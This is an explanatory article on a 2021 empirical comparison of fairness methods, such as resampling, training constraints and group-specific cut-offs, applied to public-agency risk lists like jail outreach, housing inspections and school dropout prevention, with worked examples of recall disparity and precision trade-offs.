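# Rayid Ghani's comparison of bias reduction methods on public policy problems

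## What did the study test, and on which problems?

Bias reduction methods aim to make predictive models treat groups of people more equally. Many public agencies now use such models to rank people or places by risk, and direct scarce help to those ranked highest. This help includes mental health care for people who have left jail, safety inspections for apartment buildings, and support for pupils likely to drop out. When a model identifies need less reliably in one group than in another, the first group gets less than its share of the help.

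Lamba, Rodolfa and Ghani (2021), in *An Empirical Comparison of Bias Reduction Methods on Real-World Problems*, tested a range of bias reduction methods on three problems from their work with government agencies and on one public dataset. Most of the methods reduced disparities on some problems but not others, while setting a separate cut-off score for each group consistently removed them with almost no loss of accuracy. The comparison appeared in *SIGKDD Explorations*, a data-mining periodical. A companion study by the same team, *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy* (Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani, 2020), used the same four problems to measure how much accuracy is lost when models are made fairer. It came out in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2021 and supplies many details of the set-up.

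All three authors were then at Carnegie Mellon University. Rayid Ghani, a professor of machine learning and public policy, had been chief scientist of Barack Obama's 2012 campaign. At the University of Chicago, Ghani had also founded the Data Science for Social Good fellowship, which trains data scientists on projects with governments and nonprofits. Carnegie Mellon hired Ghani in 2019, and some of the study's projects date from the Chicago years. Kit Rodolfa was a senior research scientist in Ghani's group and now works at Stanford, according to the Stanford RegLab staff profile *Kit Rodolfa*. Hemank Lamba was a postdoctoral researcher with both.

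They complained that researchers had mostly judged fairness methods on benchmark data such as Adult, an extract from the 1994 US census used to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year, or on the records behind COMPAS, a score that US courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending. Nobody has to act on a prediction about the Adult data. Its records come from a single moment, no agency has a budget for a fixed number of cases, and no programme has a purpose that would determine which kind of error does harm. In *Aequitas*, the paper that introduced an auditing toolkit from Ghani's Chicago group, Saleiro, Kuester and colleagues (2018) had already objected that much of the field relied on synthetic data, toy datasets or a single problem. Such tests could easily give practitioners too much confidence in the methods. In slides for a talk, Ghani (2022) listed "Bias reduction methods actually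 reduce bias" among practitioners' common beliefs.

### The methods and the measures

Researchers sort the methods by the stage at which they act. Pre-processing changes the training data. Lamba and colleagues tried deleting the protected attribute (the trait, such as race, that defines the groups) and six ways of resampling the records. In-processing changes the training procedure. For this stage, they tested a method by Zafar and colleagues that adds a fairness constraint to the quantity the model optimises. Post-processing leaves the trained model unchanged but changes how its scores are used. Here they tested group-specific thresholds, composites that use a different model for each group, and picking a fairer model from a large pool. Their version of group-specific thresholds came from their own earlier work, so they had a stake in how well it performed.

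The agencies in the study cannot help everyone, and this limit affects all the measurements. Suppose a county follows 1,000 people who have left jail, 200 of whom will return to jail within a year, and its outreach team has time to contact only 50. A model gives each person a risk score, and the team contacts the 50 people with the highest scores. This is called a top-k setting, with k equal to 50.

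Precision at k is the share of the selected cases that turn out to have the predicted outcome. If 30 of the 50 people selected would have gone back to jail, precision is 0.6. It measures how well the team spends its time. This is what the authors mean by accuracy.

Recall, or the true positive rate, is the share of all cases with the outcome that appear on the list. Here it is 30/200, or 0.15. Recall is normally low when k is small, since even a perfect list of 50 could include only a quarter of the 200 cases.

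Recall disparity is one group's recall divided by another's. If groups A and B each have 100 of the 200 returners, and the list includes 20 from A and 10 from B, then recall is 0.20 for A and 0.10 for B, and the disparity is 2.0. A disparity of 1.0 means the list includes the same share of each group's returners.

For a fixed k and a fixed population, precision determines overall recall, as Rodolfa and colleagues point out in the companion study, so a model that maximises one maximises the other. Neither number depends on how the 30 correct picks divide between the groups, so a team could optimise precision without noticing a disparity of 2.0.

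### Why recall disparity

A risk model can flag a case where the predicted outcome never happens (a false positive) or miss one where it does (a false negative). Which error does more harm depends on what the agency does with the list. If a court refuses bail because of a risk score, a false positive keeps someone in jail needlessly. That is why the public argument over COMPAS focused on false positives, which the news organisation ProPublica found to be nearly twice as frequent for Black defendants as for white ones. If the agency offers counselling, a false negative does more harm, because someone who needs help is not offered it, while a false positive only wastes some staff time.

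Saleiro and colleagues formalised this reasoning in the Fairness Tree, a chart of questions that leads to a recommended fairness measure. They designed it with policymakers after early users of their toolkit, both data scientists and officials, complained that they could not connect its many measures to their own problems. One question is whether the intervention will help people or hurt them. In *What is the Fairness Tree?*, a pilot interactive version from Carnegie Mellon, Cheng advises users who cannot answer a question to follow each branch to its end and choose between the two measures they reach.

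For programmes that help people, the chart leads to several measures of false negatives. The authors chose recall, the share of cases that a list reaches, because it can show gaps between groups that the false negative rate hides when a programme can help only a few people. Rodolfa, Higuera Mendieta and colleagues (2020), in *Case Study*, described how the Los Angeles City Attorney's Office intended to prepare social service plans for the 150 people most likely to face a new misdemeanour case. Of the 415,614 people in the pool, 18,374 had a new case or jail booking within six months. A list of 150 can reach at most 0.8% of them, so the false negative rate, the share that the list misses, is above 99% for any model. Recall was 0.66% for white people and 0.81% for the best-served group, a ratio of 1.23. The matching false negative rates were 99.34% and 99.19%, a ratio of 1.00 to two decimal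 places.

The false omission rate is no better. It is the share of people left off the list who turn out to have the outcome. When the list is tiny, this rate barely differs from each group's base rate (the share of the whole group with the outcome), whichever model the office uses. Yet Saleiro and colleagues chose this measure in 2018 when they audited what appears to be the same project, with 150 places, around 400,000 people and 73% precision. The Fairness Tree therefore narrows the choice of measure but does not make it automatic.

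The ethical argument for recall is based on its link to "equality of opportunity", a standard that Hardt and colleagues proposed in 2016. Equal recall means that people with the same need have the same chance of a place on the list, whatever their group. The argument assumes that a place on the list is a benefit and that the recorded outcome represents need. The second assumption is harder to defend when the outcome is a jail booking, which reflects policing as well as a person's troubles.

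Later evidence from Johnson County partly supports the assumption that people benefit from being selected. In *Breaking the Cycle of Incarceration With Targeted Mental Health Outreach*, Rodolfa, Yoder and colleagues (2025) reported a randomised trial that was still running when the 2021 comparison appeared. Among the people at highest predicted risk, outreach raised use of the county mental health centre's services by 10.8 percentage points, from 16% in the control group. Returns to jail fell by 3.7 points from 51%, but this could easily be chance (p = 0.41), so whether outreach kept people out of jail is unsettled.

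### The four problems

| Problem | Predicted outcome | Entities | Base rate | k | Protected attribute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Johnson County, Kansas | New jail booking within 12 months | 61,192 | 12% | 500 | Race |
| San Jose, California | Housing violation within a year | 4,593 | 43% | 500 | Median neighbourhood income |
| El Salvador | Pupil does not return the next school year | 801,242 | 25% | 10,000 | Age relative to grade |
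| DonorsChoose | Project not fully funded within 4 months | 210,310 | 24% | 1,000 | School poverty level |

In Johnson County, a suburban area near Kansas City, the mental health centre wanted to reach people before a crisis. The model covered residents with a history of mental health need who had left jail within the past three years, and it used records from the centre, the jail, the police and the ambulance service. The 500 places correspond to four months of outreach. Most of the analysis compares white with non-white people, and the companion study also separates Black and Hispanic residents.

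San Jose's inspectors are responsible for more than 4,500 properties with three or more units and cannot visit them all every year. The city already sorted properties into risk tiers but revised them only every three to six years. On past data, the model's precision was 30% higher than the tiers', and a four-month field trial in 2017 confirmed its predictive accuracy. The authors compared neighbourhoods with median incomes above and below $55,000. They class an inspection as help because it protects tenants. Saleiro and colleagues, however, had used housing inspections that lead to fines and repair costs as their example of a punitive intervention. The same visit can help the tenant and punish the landlord, and the case for recall disparity holds only from the tenant's side.

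Between 15% and 29% of El Salvador's pupils failed to return to school each year from 2010 to 2016, and the Ministry of Education could not afford to support everyone at risk. The study covered the state of San Salvador, which had about 300,000 pupils in each yearly cohort, and used a list of 10,000 pupils to support. At a base rate of 25%, about 75,000 pupils in a cohort would leave, so a list containing only such pupils would reach about 13% of them. The protected group is over-age pupils, those at least two standard deviations older than the average for their grade.

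DonorsChoose is a US nonprofit through which teachers ask the public to pay for classroom supplies. It released its data for a 2014 competition, and the authors added this problem because they could not share the other three datasets. No partner agency took part. The authors imagined a service that could review and improve 1,000 struggling requests in two months. They compared schools where at least 65% of pupils qualify for free or cheaper lunches with other schools.

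Only Johnson County involves race, so the study's findings on racial disparities come from a single county. The researchers also chose which groups to compare partly because early models showed disparities between them. In El Salvador, the ministry was also worried about gender and the urban-rural divide, but the researchers chose age relative to grade after their first models showed large gaps there. In San Jose, early models had also favoured richer areas. This selection makes sense for a study of remedies, but it means that the four cases cannot show how often agencies' models are unfair.

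### Testing on later periods

The authors used temporal validation, which means they trained models on past data and tested them on a later period, with a gap long enough for the outcomes to become known. Another common method is to test on a randomly chosen part of the data, but this assumes that next year will resemble last year, which is a poor assumption where policing, school budgets or inspection rules change. Testing a list dated April 2018, for example, requires jail records up to April 2019, but the training data can't include anything from after April 2018, because no agency could have had that information when the list was made.

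According to the companion study, the researchers trained a pool of candidate models on one cohort, then used the next cohort to choose among them and set the cut-offs for each group. They retrained the models with the newer data, applied them with those cut-offs to a third, later cohort, and measured precision and recall disparity there. This tests whether a correction that works on one cohort still works on the next. They repeated the process over ten cohorts for Johnson County, ten for DonorsChoose, nine for San Jose and only five for El Salvador, and averaged the results. Some of the estimates for El Salvador have wide margins of error.

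Lamba and colleagues tried many candidate models because nobody knows beforehand which type will suit a problem. The candidates included logistic regression, decision trees and random forests, which average many trees, each under many settings. The combinations of settings they list come to about 50 candidates for Johnson County and nearly 600 for San Jose. None of these models optimises precision at k directly, so the researchers used that measure to choose among them. The model with the best precision at k, chosen without regard to fairness, became the baseline for every method.

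The code for all four problems is public, including the files that define the input variables. For DonorsChoose, the researchers also provide the model outputs and a step-by-step notebook. The agencies' records for the other problems are confidential under data use agreements. In 2025 Rodolfa and colleagues still could not release the Johnson County data and invited interested researchers to contact them. Outsiders can therefore fully check only the DonorsChoose problem, in which no agency took part and race plays no role.

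## What happened when the other methods were tried?

Before applying any method, Lamba and colleagues compared recall between groups in the unadjusted models. On all four problems, it was 30 to 100% higher for one group than for another. In the companion study, Rodolfa and colleagues gave a wider range for the same problems, from 50% higher recall for white people in Johnson County to a 250% disparity in El Salvador. They do not explain why the ranges differ. The El Salvador figure is the least certain because it is an average of only five cohorts, one of which had little disparity. In Johnson County the gap persisted over time, with recall 40 to 100% higher for white people than for Black people in the models with the best precision.

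### Removing the protected attribute

Lamba and colleagues expected little from deleting the protected attribute, but they included this remedy because officials, managers and students they had worked with kept proposing it.

Even with race deleted, other variables carry much of the same information. The Johnson County data had 3,465 input variables, including police contacts and past jail stays, and any that differ between racial groups can stand in for race. Deleting all of these as well would ruin the model, because many of them also predict a return to jail.

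Deleting the group column can also remove information that helps the protected group. Suppose two past bookings signal a high risk in group B but only a moderate risk in group A. A model that has the group column can score B's members higher. Without it, the model has to apply the same average risk to both groups, so B's true cases rank lower on the list.

Deleting the attribute narrowed the disparity somewhat in crowdfunding and El Salvador but did not eliminate it, and in El Salvador precision fell moderately. In San Jose, the deletion changed neither fairness nor precision. In Johnson County, the models were somewhat less fair on average without race than with it. A county that dropped race from its data altogether could therefore widen the gap and have no way to tell.

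### Resampling the training data

Resampling changes the mix of records the model learns from. Lamba and colleagues started with three guesses about what might help. Using equal numbers of records from both groups might make errors in each group count equally during training. Giving the two groups equal outcome rates might stop the model from using group membership as a predictor. Setting the outcome rate to 50% might fix problems that arise when the outcome is rare. They combined these ideas into six strategies.

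| Strategy | Ratio of protected to other records | Outcome rate in protected group | Outcome rate in other group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1:1 | Original | Original |
| 2 | Original | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | Original | Same as other group | Original |
| 4 | Original | 50% | Original |
| 5 | 1:1 | 50% | 50% |
| 6 | 1:1 | Same as other group | Original |

The researchers carried out each strategy by undersampling, which deletes records, and by oversampling, which duplicates randomly chosen ones. For example, if 120 of a group's 1,000 records have the outcome, reaching a 50% rate requires either deleting 760 of the others or duplicating records with the outcome until there are 880. This made twelve versions for each problem. They resampled only the training data and tested every model on later cohorts with their original mix.

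Over- and undersampling gave similar results, so discarding records did little harm. The strategy and the problem mattered much more. Many of the strategies made the models fairer in crowdfunding and El Salvador, where deleting the protected attribute had also helped, but none produced a fair list in Johnson County or San Jose. The authors suggest that resampling and deletion both work by making group membership less useful to the model. In crowdfunding, all four strategies that give both groups the same outcome rate (2, 3, 5 and 6) reduced the disparity, which supports this explanation. There is little reason to expect equal rates to remove a disparity that has another source, such as inputs that predict the outcome better for one group.

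The effects of Strategy 4 varied the most, from almost none to large disparities in either direction. It raises the protected group's outcome rate to 50% and leaves the other group's rate unchanged. In Johnson County, where 12% of people return to jail, this makes the protected group appear roughly four times as risky as everyone else in the training data. Group membership, or any variable correlated with it, then becomes a powerful predictor. In San Jose, where the base rate is already 43%, it changes much less.

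In crowdfunding, strategy 4 left no project from the protected group on the list. This made the disparity infinite, and the authors omitted the result from their chart. The exclusion of these projects is puzzling because only 24% of all projects go unfunded, so training data in which half of the poorer schools' projects go unfunded should push those projects up the list. Lamba and colleagues note only that the effect depends on the original rates.

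An agency has no rule for picking a resampling strategy in advance. It would have to try many and check each on later data, with no assurance that any would work. The authors' overview chart, which compares most of the methods, includes only the best-performing resampling runs, so it shows better results than an agency choosing a strategy in advance could expect.

### A fairness constraint during training

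For in-processing, the researchers used a method that Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2016), in *Fairness Beyond Disparate Treatment & Disparate Impact*, designed to equalise error rates between groups. Training normally searches for the parameters θ that minimise a loss L(θ), a measure of how far the predictions are from the truth. The method adds a condition to this search. For false negatives, the full problem is:

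minimise L(θ), subject to −ε ≤ P(ŷ ≠ y | z = 0, y = 1) − P(ŷ ≠ y | z = 1, y = 1) ≤ ε

Here y is the true outcome, ŷ the predicted one and z the group. Each probability is one group's false negative rate, and ε is the largest difference allowed between the two. Recall equals one minus the false negative rate, so the groups' recall can also differ by at most ε. Lamba and colleagues set ε to 0.0001, a hundredth of a percentage point, because they wanted to remove the disparity entirely.

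This condition is hard to optimise directly, so Zafar and colleagues used an approximation. They measured how far each missed case lies on the wrong side of the classifier's boundary and kept the covariance between that distance and group membership close to zero. Their procedure cannot guarantee the best solution, and it becomes less reliable on small datasets. On the COMPAS records, with 2,639 training examples, it cut the gap in false negative rates between Black and white defendants from 30 percentage points to 10, while accuracy fell from 66.8% to 66.2%. Some disparity remained even under the conditions they designed the method for.

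A list of fixed length creates another difficulty. In the earlier example of a county with 1,000 people, 100 in group A and 100 in group B will return to jail, and the team can contact 50 people. The classifier predicts a return for everyone who scores above 0.5. Suppose 60 future returners in each group score above 0.5 after training. Recall is then 0.60 for both groups, so the model meets the constraint exactly.

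But the classifier has flagged 180 people, and the team has only 50 places. The team therefore raises the cut-off to 0.8, which leaves 50 people. If A's returners mostly score around 0.9 and B's around 0.6, the list might contain 30 returners from A and 10 from B. Recall is then 0.30 for A and 0.10 for B, a disparity of 3.0, although the model still satisfies the constraint at 0.5. In Zafar and colleagues' covariance, a returner on the correct side of the boundary counts as zero whether the score is 0.51 or 0.99. Training therefore doesn't directly limit how the two groups' returners rank above the boundary, and the team uses that ranking to fill the 50 places.

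Other methods can have the same difficulty. Chen and Wu (2020), in *Towards Threshold Invariant Fair Classification*, pointed out that two groups can have equal shares above one cut-off but quite different score distributions, so moving the cut-off makes the shares unequal. Recall would be equal at every cut-off if people with the outcome had the same distribution of scores in both groups. Chen and Wu proposed training models towards that stricter goal, but the 2021 comparison did not include their approach.

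In the comparison, the constraint reduced disparities only slightly on three problems and made them appreciably worse in El Salvador. Rodolfa and colleagues also compared the top 500 people in Johnson County under a constrained and an unconstrained model, and found the constrained list no more equal. Lamba and colleagues attribute the result to a mismatch between existing methods and problems with a fixed number of places, and say they are not judging Zafar's method or in-processing in general. That is reasonable, since the method could still suit a cheap medical test that every flagged patient can have. However, they reported disparities only for the top-k lists. Without the figures at the original boundary, readers cannot tell how much of the failure came from moving the cut-off and how much from the constraint not being fully met.

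### Choosing a fairer model from the pool

A team that trains dozens of models can also pick one that happens to be fairer. Lamba and colleagues tried two rules for doing so, each at eight levels of strictness.

Under a disparity constraint, the researchers set a maximum disparity, which ranged from a loose 5.0 down to exact equality at 1.0, and chose the most precise model within it. If no model met the limit, they chose the one that came closest. Under an accuracy constraint, they allowed precision to fall a set amount, from 0 to 0.60, below that of the best model and chose the fairest model in that range. They call these amounts percentage points, but they are presumably fractions, with 0.05 meaning five points, because a limit of 0.6 of a point could not produce the large losses they describe.

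Both rules led to much the same results. In crowdfunding, selection could remove the disparity, but only by giving up nearly half of the precision. According to Rodolfa and colleagues, the unadjusted crowdfunding model was about twice as precise as a random choice, so the fair model could not have been much better than random. A random list has equal recall on average because every project has the same chance of being listed, so a weak enough model can look fair without being very useful.

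In Johnson County, the researchers gave up a lot of precision, and the average disparity was still 1.27. In San Jose, neither rule reduced the disparity at any level. The companion study suggests why selection worked poorly in Johnson County. In the cohort that the authors examined most closely, every unadjusted model had a significant disparity, so the pool contained no fair model to choose.

Plotted on a chart, these results show how much precision is lost by selecting a fairer model from this particular pool. They do not prove that fairness requires a loss of accuracy. Economists and engineers call such a curve a Pareto frontier, which joins the options that nobody can improve on one measure without losing on the other. The options here are only the models that the researchers happened to train, and they had trained none of them to be fair. Another type of model or another setting might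 have matched the best precision with less disparity, which would have moved the curve. The curve also leaves out anything an agency can do with a model's scores after training, such as using separate cut-offs.

### Methods the comparison left out

The comparison covers some families of methods far better than others. Among pre-processing methods, Lamba and colleagues tested resampling thoroughly but left out relabelling (changing some recorded outcomes), perturbing the data, and removing correlations between the protected attribute and the other inputs. The last omission matters because those correlations are a main reason why deleting the attribute alone fails.

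The researchers tested only one in-processing method. They excluded Fairlearn, a widely used open-source toolkit from Microsoft, because it gave yes-or-no predictions rather than scores that could be ranked. In the example above, a team with 50 places and 180 flagged people would have to choose at random. About 33 of the 50 people chosen would be future returners, compared with 40 if the team took those with the highest scores. The researchers had tried selecting at random from Fairlearn's positive predictions on the crowdfunding data for a tutorial, and it performed poorly. In *FairGBM*, Cruz, Belém and colleagues (2022) raised the same objection to Fairlearn's main algorithm, which they considered incompatible with a fixed number of positive predictions.

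In 2021, Lamba and colleagues knew of no in-processing method designed for fairness within the top k. Researchers have since started to fill this gap. Cruz and colleagues built fairness constraints into gradient-boosted trees, a type of model that works well on tabular records, and let users enforce them at a chosen error rate instead of the default boundary of 0.5. On bank-account fraud data and five public benchmarks, their method predicted better than other in-processing methods at the same level of fairness. Pedro Saleiro, who led the work on the Aequitas toolkit, was a co-author.

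Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Rank with Top-K Fairness*, went further and built the list's length into the training. Their algorithm estimates the score needed to enter the top k and penalises differences between groups only above that score. It equalises exposure, a weight that rises with an item's score, averaged over all members of each group. Exposure ignores who has the outcome, so a group with twice the rate of need would get no more places per head. Zhang and colleagues tested the algorithm on film ratings, and the groups they compared included horror films, documentaries and films from before 1990.

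*Generalizing Fair Top-k Selection* (2026) keeps one scoring formula for everyone and searches for small changes to its weights that bring each group's share of the list close to its share of the population. When need differs between groups, this goal also differs from equal recall. The 2021 results are therefore strong evidence against relying on attribute deletion or resampling, but only weak evidence about what training-time methods designed for short lists could achieve.

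## How do separate cut-offs work, and why did they cost so little accuracy?

Zafar's constraint equalised recall at one cut-off, but the agency needed a different one. Group-specific thresholds avoid this mismatch because they apply directly to the list of k places. People keep their rank within their group, and only the number of places each group receives changes.

### The procedure

Rodolfa and colleagues first described the steps in their Los Angeles study. The agency starts with a past cohort whose outcomes it already knows.

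1. Rank the people in each group by risk score, breaking ties at random.
2. Go down each group's ranking and note, at every person, the group's recall up to that point.
3. Merge the groups into one list, ordered by this recall figure instead of by score.
4. Take the first k people on the merged list and count how many come from each group.
5. In the next cohort, give each group that number of places and fill them with its highest-scoring members.

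Recall rises only when the ranking reaches someone with the outcome, so a person without it has the same recall as the person ranked just above them. A group with more false positives in its ranking therefore needs more places to reach a given recall, and the counts in step 4 account for this.

Apart from ties, only one way of dividing the k places among the groups equalises recall. Going further down a group's ranking can add cases but never remove any, so raising recall in every group takes more places, and only one level of recall uses exactly k. Because places can't be split, the match can be off by about one case.

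Other methods that keep the order within each group produce the same list. *OxonFair* (2024), which describes a fairness toolkit, starts with a different goal, which is to raise the recall of the worst-served group as far as possible without selecting more than a set share of people. While one group has lower recall than the others, moving a place to it raises the minimum, so the search ends only when recall is equal. Goethals, Delaney and colleagues (2024) proved in *Resource-constrained Fairness* that this happens with any harm that shrinks as a group receives more places.

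Two published methods, one by Celis and colleagues and one by Menon and Williamson, look more elaborate because they solve an optimisation problem to correct a model's scores. In a supplement to the companion study, Rodolfa and colleagues showed that for recall, the corrected score in Celis's method reduces to

s(x) = [1 + λ_g / P(G = g, Y = 1)] · P(Y = 1 | x) − 0.5

Here P(Y = 1 | x) is the estimated risk of a person with characteristics x, g is the person's group, and λ_g is a number that the method sets for each group. The part in square brackets is the same for everyone in a group, so it rescales the group's scores without reordering them. If it is 1 for group A and 1.25 for group B, the corrected score is positive above a risk of 0.5 in A and above 0.4 in B, which gives the groups separate cut-offs. Because the two methods are equivalent here, Lamba and colleagues did not test them separately.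 The equivalence holds only when the agency knows everyone's group and wants to balance a single measure. Celis's method can also balance several measures or work with estimated group membership.

Step 5 carries forward counts instead of scores because scores drift, while the counts always add up to k. Suppose last year's cut-offs were 0.70 for A and 0.62 for B. If this year's scores run slightly higher, 130 people might pass when there are only 100 places. The agency will also have retrained its model, which may put the scores on a different scale.

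In effect, the method gives each group a quota based on how much need the group had in an earlier cohort and how well the model identified it. If either changes, the quota will be wrong until the agency recalculates it. In Johnson County, the outcome takes 12 months to observe, so the newest usable cohort is always at least a year old.

### A worked example

The following numbers are invented. Group A contains 200 people with the outcome, group B contains 100, and the agency has 100 places. The first row shows a single cut-off for everyone. The other two show the list after the agency equalises recall, under different assumptions about how well the model predicts in group B.

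| | Places for A (correct) | Places for B (correct) | Recall in A | Recall in B | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One cut-off | 74 (54) | 26 (18) | 0.27 | 0.18 | 0.72 |
| Equal recall, B predicted as well as A | 66 (48) | 34 (24) | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.72 |
| Equal recall, B predicted less well | 64 (46) | 36 (23) | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.69 |

With one cut-off, recall is 1.5 times as high in A as in B. In the second row, the agency moves eight places from A to B, and recall becomes equal in the two groups. Precision stays the same because six of the eight people who lose a place would have had the outcome, as would six of the eight who gain one.

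In the third row, the agency moves ten places from A to B. It loses eight correct picks in A and gains only five in B, because the model is worse at finding the next cases in B. Recall is equal again, but precision falls by three points.

The same arithmetic works for any two groups. Let G be the gap in recall, N_A and N_B the number of cases in each group, a the share of A's surrendered places that were correct, and b the share of B's new places that are correct. The number of places to move, m, and the resulting change in precision are

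m = G / (a/N_A + b/N_B)

change in precision = m(b − a) / k

In the second row, a and b are both 0.75, so m is 0.09/0.01125 = 8 and precision doesn't change. In the third, a is 0.8 and b is 0.5, so m is 10 and precision falls by 0.03. Equalizing recall therefore has little effect on precision when few places have to move, or when the new picks are about as accurate as the ones they replace.

Some people lose help even when precision stays the same. In the second row, six people in A who would have had the outcome no longer receive help. With a fixed number of places, an agency cannot raise one group's recall without lowering another's.

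### Results on later cohorts

Separate cut-offs made the lists fairer on all four problems, and Lamba and colleagues report that the cut-offs removed the disparity entirely "in most cases". The loss of precision was negligible in every setting. The authors also added separate cut-offs to models already treated with the other methods. This consistently made the lists fairer, even where the other method had failed, but precision was no better than with separate cut-offs alone.

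Rodolfa and colleagues measured the loss of accuracy more closely in the companion study. For one Johnson County cohort, with outcomes from April 2018 to April 2019, they compared every model in the pool with and without the adjustment. Precision fell by 0.0006 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.0087. On a list of 500, this is an average loss of about a third of one correct pick, with a typical spread of about four picks either way. The average includes weak models that the county would never have used.

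They then compared the selected models over all the cohorts. In all four problems, the precision of the adjusted and unadjusted models differed by at most one percentage point. Each p-value in the table is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the adjustment had no effect.

| Problem | p-value | One percentage point of the list |
|---|---|---|
| Johnson County | 0.84 | 5 people |
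| San Jose | 0.47 | 5 properties |
| El Salvador | 0.71 | 100 pupils |
| DonorsChoose | 0.83 | 10 projects |

With only five to ten cohorts per problem, high p-values cannot prove that the adjustment did not reduce precision. The size of the differences is better evidence. Precision varied more between cohorts than it changed with the adjustment, so an agency would struggle to notice the loss. Still, on El Salvador's list of 10,000, a loss of just under one percentage point would mean almost 100 fewer pupils correctly identified.

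In Johnson County, the researchers also varied the list size and found nearly identical precision with and without the adjustment at every size they tried. A single model with separate cut-offs reduced the disparities for both Black and Hispanic people at all these sizes. Over time, recall for Black and white people stayed close to equal. The results for Hispanic people, who make up about 11% of each cohort, varied more.

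It made no practical difference whether the researchers adjusted all the models before choosing the best or chose the most precise model first and adjusted only that one. An agency can therefore add separate cut-offs to a model it already uses.

### A different model for each group

Lamba and colleagues also tested composite models, an idea from Dwork and colleagues. A single model may miss patterns that matter in only one group, so a composite uses a different model for each group. In one version, they trained all the models on everyone's records and then picked the best one for each group. In the other, called decoupled training, they also trained models on each group's records alone.

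Raw scores from two models are not comparable, because a score of 0.7 may mean a different risk in each. The researchers therefore used the same recall-equalising procedure as before to build a single list of k people. The composites reduced disparities on all four problems, but the separate cut-offs could have caused this rather than the separate models.

Two findings suggest that the cut-offs were responsible. First, the composites were no more precise than a single model with separate cut-offs, though they should have been if separate models predicted better within each group. The only hint of a gain was in El Salvador, and it was far from statistically significant. Second, the researchers built composites with one shared cut-off, and these were neither fairer nor more precise than the original models. This second finding is weaker evidence, because a shared cut-off treats scores from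 different models as comparable when they may not be.

Composites also did worse with small groups. In San Jose, by far the smallest dataset, decoupled training lost considerable precision and reversed the disparity, so that it favoured the other group. In Johnson County, composites equalised recall less effectively for Hispanic people, especially on short lists.

Rodolfa and colleagues suggest that overfitting is the cause. When a team compares dozens of models on a small group, the model that scores best has often done so by chance in that cohort. The team then overestimates how precise the model will be for that group and gives the group too few places. In the next cohort the model performs worse, and the group's recall falls short. This is less of a problem with a single model, because the team chooses it on the full list and any drop in its performance is likely to affect all groups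 similarly.

To test the overfitting explanation, the researchers resampled the Johnson County data, varying the Hispanic share of the population from 5% to 38% while keeping the ratio of Black to white people constant. Composites did worse than the single model when the Hispanic share was low, but did as well once that share passed 20%. This fits the explanation and gives agencies little reason to prefer the more complicated composites.

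### Why the cost was low

The authors offer two conjectures about why accuracy fell so little, though they did not set out to explain it. One is that short lists make the adjustment easy. When an agency can help only the people at highest risk, the cut-off is high, and many of the people just above and just below it will have the outcome. Moving a few places then shifts many correct picks from one group to the other. In the formula, a and b are both large, so m is small. If the agency had many more places, the cut-off would fall to a region with fewer true cases, and the agency would have to move more places to close the same gap.

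The other conjecture is that the models predicted about equally well for the groups compared, which keeps a and b close. If the available data are much less informative about one group, that group will tend to have lower recall to begin with, and each place it gains will produce fewer correct picks.

There is also a more general reason why small corrections reduce accuracy so little. If a score corresponds to the same risk in both groups, people at a shared cut-off are equally likely to have the outcome, whichever group they belong to. Replacing the first few people from one group with people from the other therefore barely reduces accuracy. Each further replacement reduces it more, because the two cut-offs move apart and the people exchanged differ more in risk.

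In the Johnson County experiment with list sizes, the loss of precision stayed negligible as the list grew. This did not match the conjecture about short lists, under which longer lists should lose more precision. Either the researchers did not try long enough lists, or list length matters less than they thought.

Goethals and colleagues ran a broader test on six public datasets, including Adult and COMPAS, and varied the share of people selected from 1% to 100%. Averaged over all these shares, equalizing recall lowered precision by between 0.000 and 0.014, which is also small. However, on four of the six datasets the loss was largest when few people were selected, the opposite of what the conjecture predicts. They partly agree with Rodolfa and colleagues that very short lists can make fairness possible with almost no loss of precision, but only if the base rate is much higher than the share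 selected and the model is good enough.

The 2021 problems seem to meet the first of these conditions. El Salvador's list covers about 3% of pupils in a cohort, while 25% drop out. San Jose's covers about 11% of properties, and 43% have violations. With so many more cases than places, an agency can make many different lists that are about equally precise. Even with a short list, it can't do this if there are fewer cases than places or the model is weak.

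Goethals and colleagues also show that a short list doesn't guarantee a small loss of precision. They express the loss as the share of people whose places change multiplied by the average loss per exchange. A short list limits how many people can change places, and so how much accuracy over the whole population can fall. But precision is measured only over the k people selected, so in principle an adjustment could replace every correct pick with a wrong one.

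Their results support the conjecture about similar predictability more clearly. When they added random noise to the Adult data for the disadvantaged group alone, the loss of accuracy from equalizing recall grew, and it grew faster than the loss from selecting equal shares of each group. Adding noise to everyone's data reduced the loss because it narrowed the gap between the groups. The loss was also smaller when the disadvantaged group was smaller, since fewer places had to move between groups. These tests used an ordinary split into training and test data, so they do not show how the losses change from year to year.

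In *Fairness in Limited Resources Settings*, Bachmat and Livni Navon (2026) proved that the loss of accuracy has no upper limit in theory. In an invented extreme case, groups A and B each have 1,000 people, including 100 with the outcome, and the agency has 100 places. The model identifies A's cases perfectly but does no better than chance in B, where one pick in ten is correct. Without an adjustment, all the places go to A and precision is 1.0. Equal recall requires about 9 correct picks from each group, which takes 9 places in A and 91 in B. Precision falls to about 0.18, and most of the places go to people in B who do not have the outcome.

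For such cases, they propose a weaker standard that compares each group's correct picks with the number it would have if it received every place. In the example, those maximums are 100 for A and 10 for B. Giving each group 50 places lets both reach half their maximum, with a precision of 0.55. With two groups, this rule always gives at least half as many correct picks as the best unadjusted list. But it gives up equal recall, since the list reaches 50% of A's cases and only 5% of B's.

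The small losses in the 2021 problems suggest that none of them came close to this extreme. An agency with much poorer records for one group can't assume its own losses would be small. It can check beforehand by counting how many correct picks it would have lost in one group and gained in the other in a past cohort.

### Was the result built in?

The procedure sets each group's recall directly, and the study judges all the methods by recall. On the cohort that supplies the counts, separate cut-offs are bound to win because they equalise recall by construction, so a test on that cohort would be uninformative.

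However, the researchers measured the results on a later cohort, where nothing guarantees equal recall. The counts could have gone out of date, for example if one group's share of the cases had grown. San Jose's decoupled models and Johnson County's composites used the same procedure and still missed equal recall in later data. A single model with separate cut-offs came close to equal recall over several years, but this is an empirical finding. The small loss of precision is also an empirical finding, because the procedure does nothing to limit it.

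Targeting the right measure was not enough either, since selecting models under a disparity constraint also targets recall among the top k and still failed in Johnson County and San Jose.

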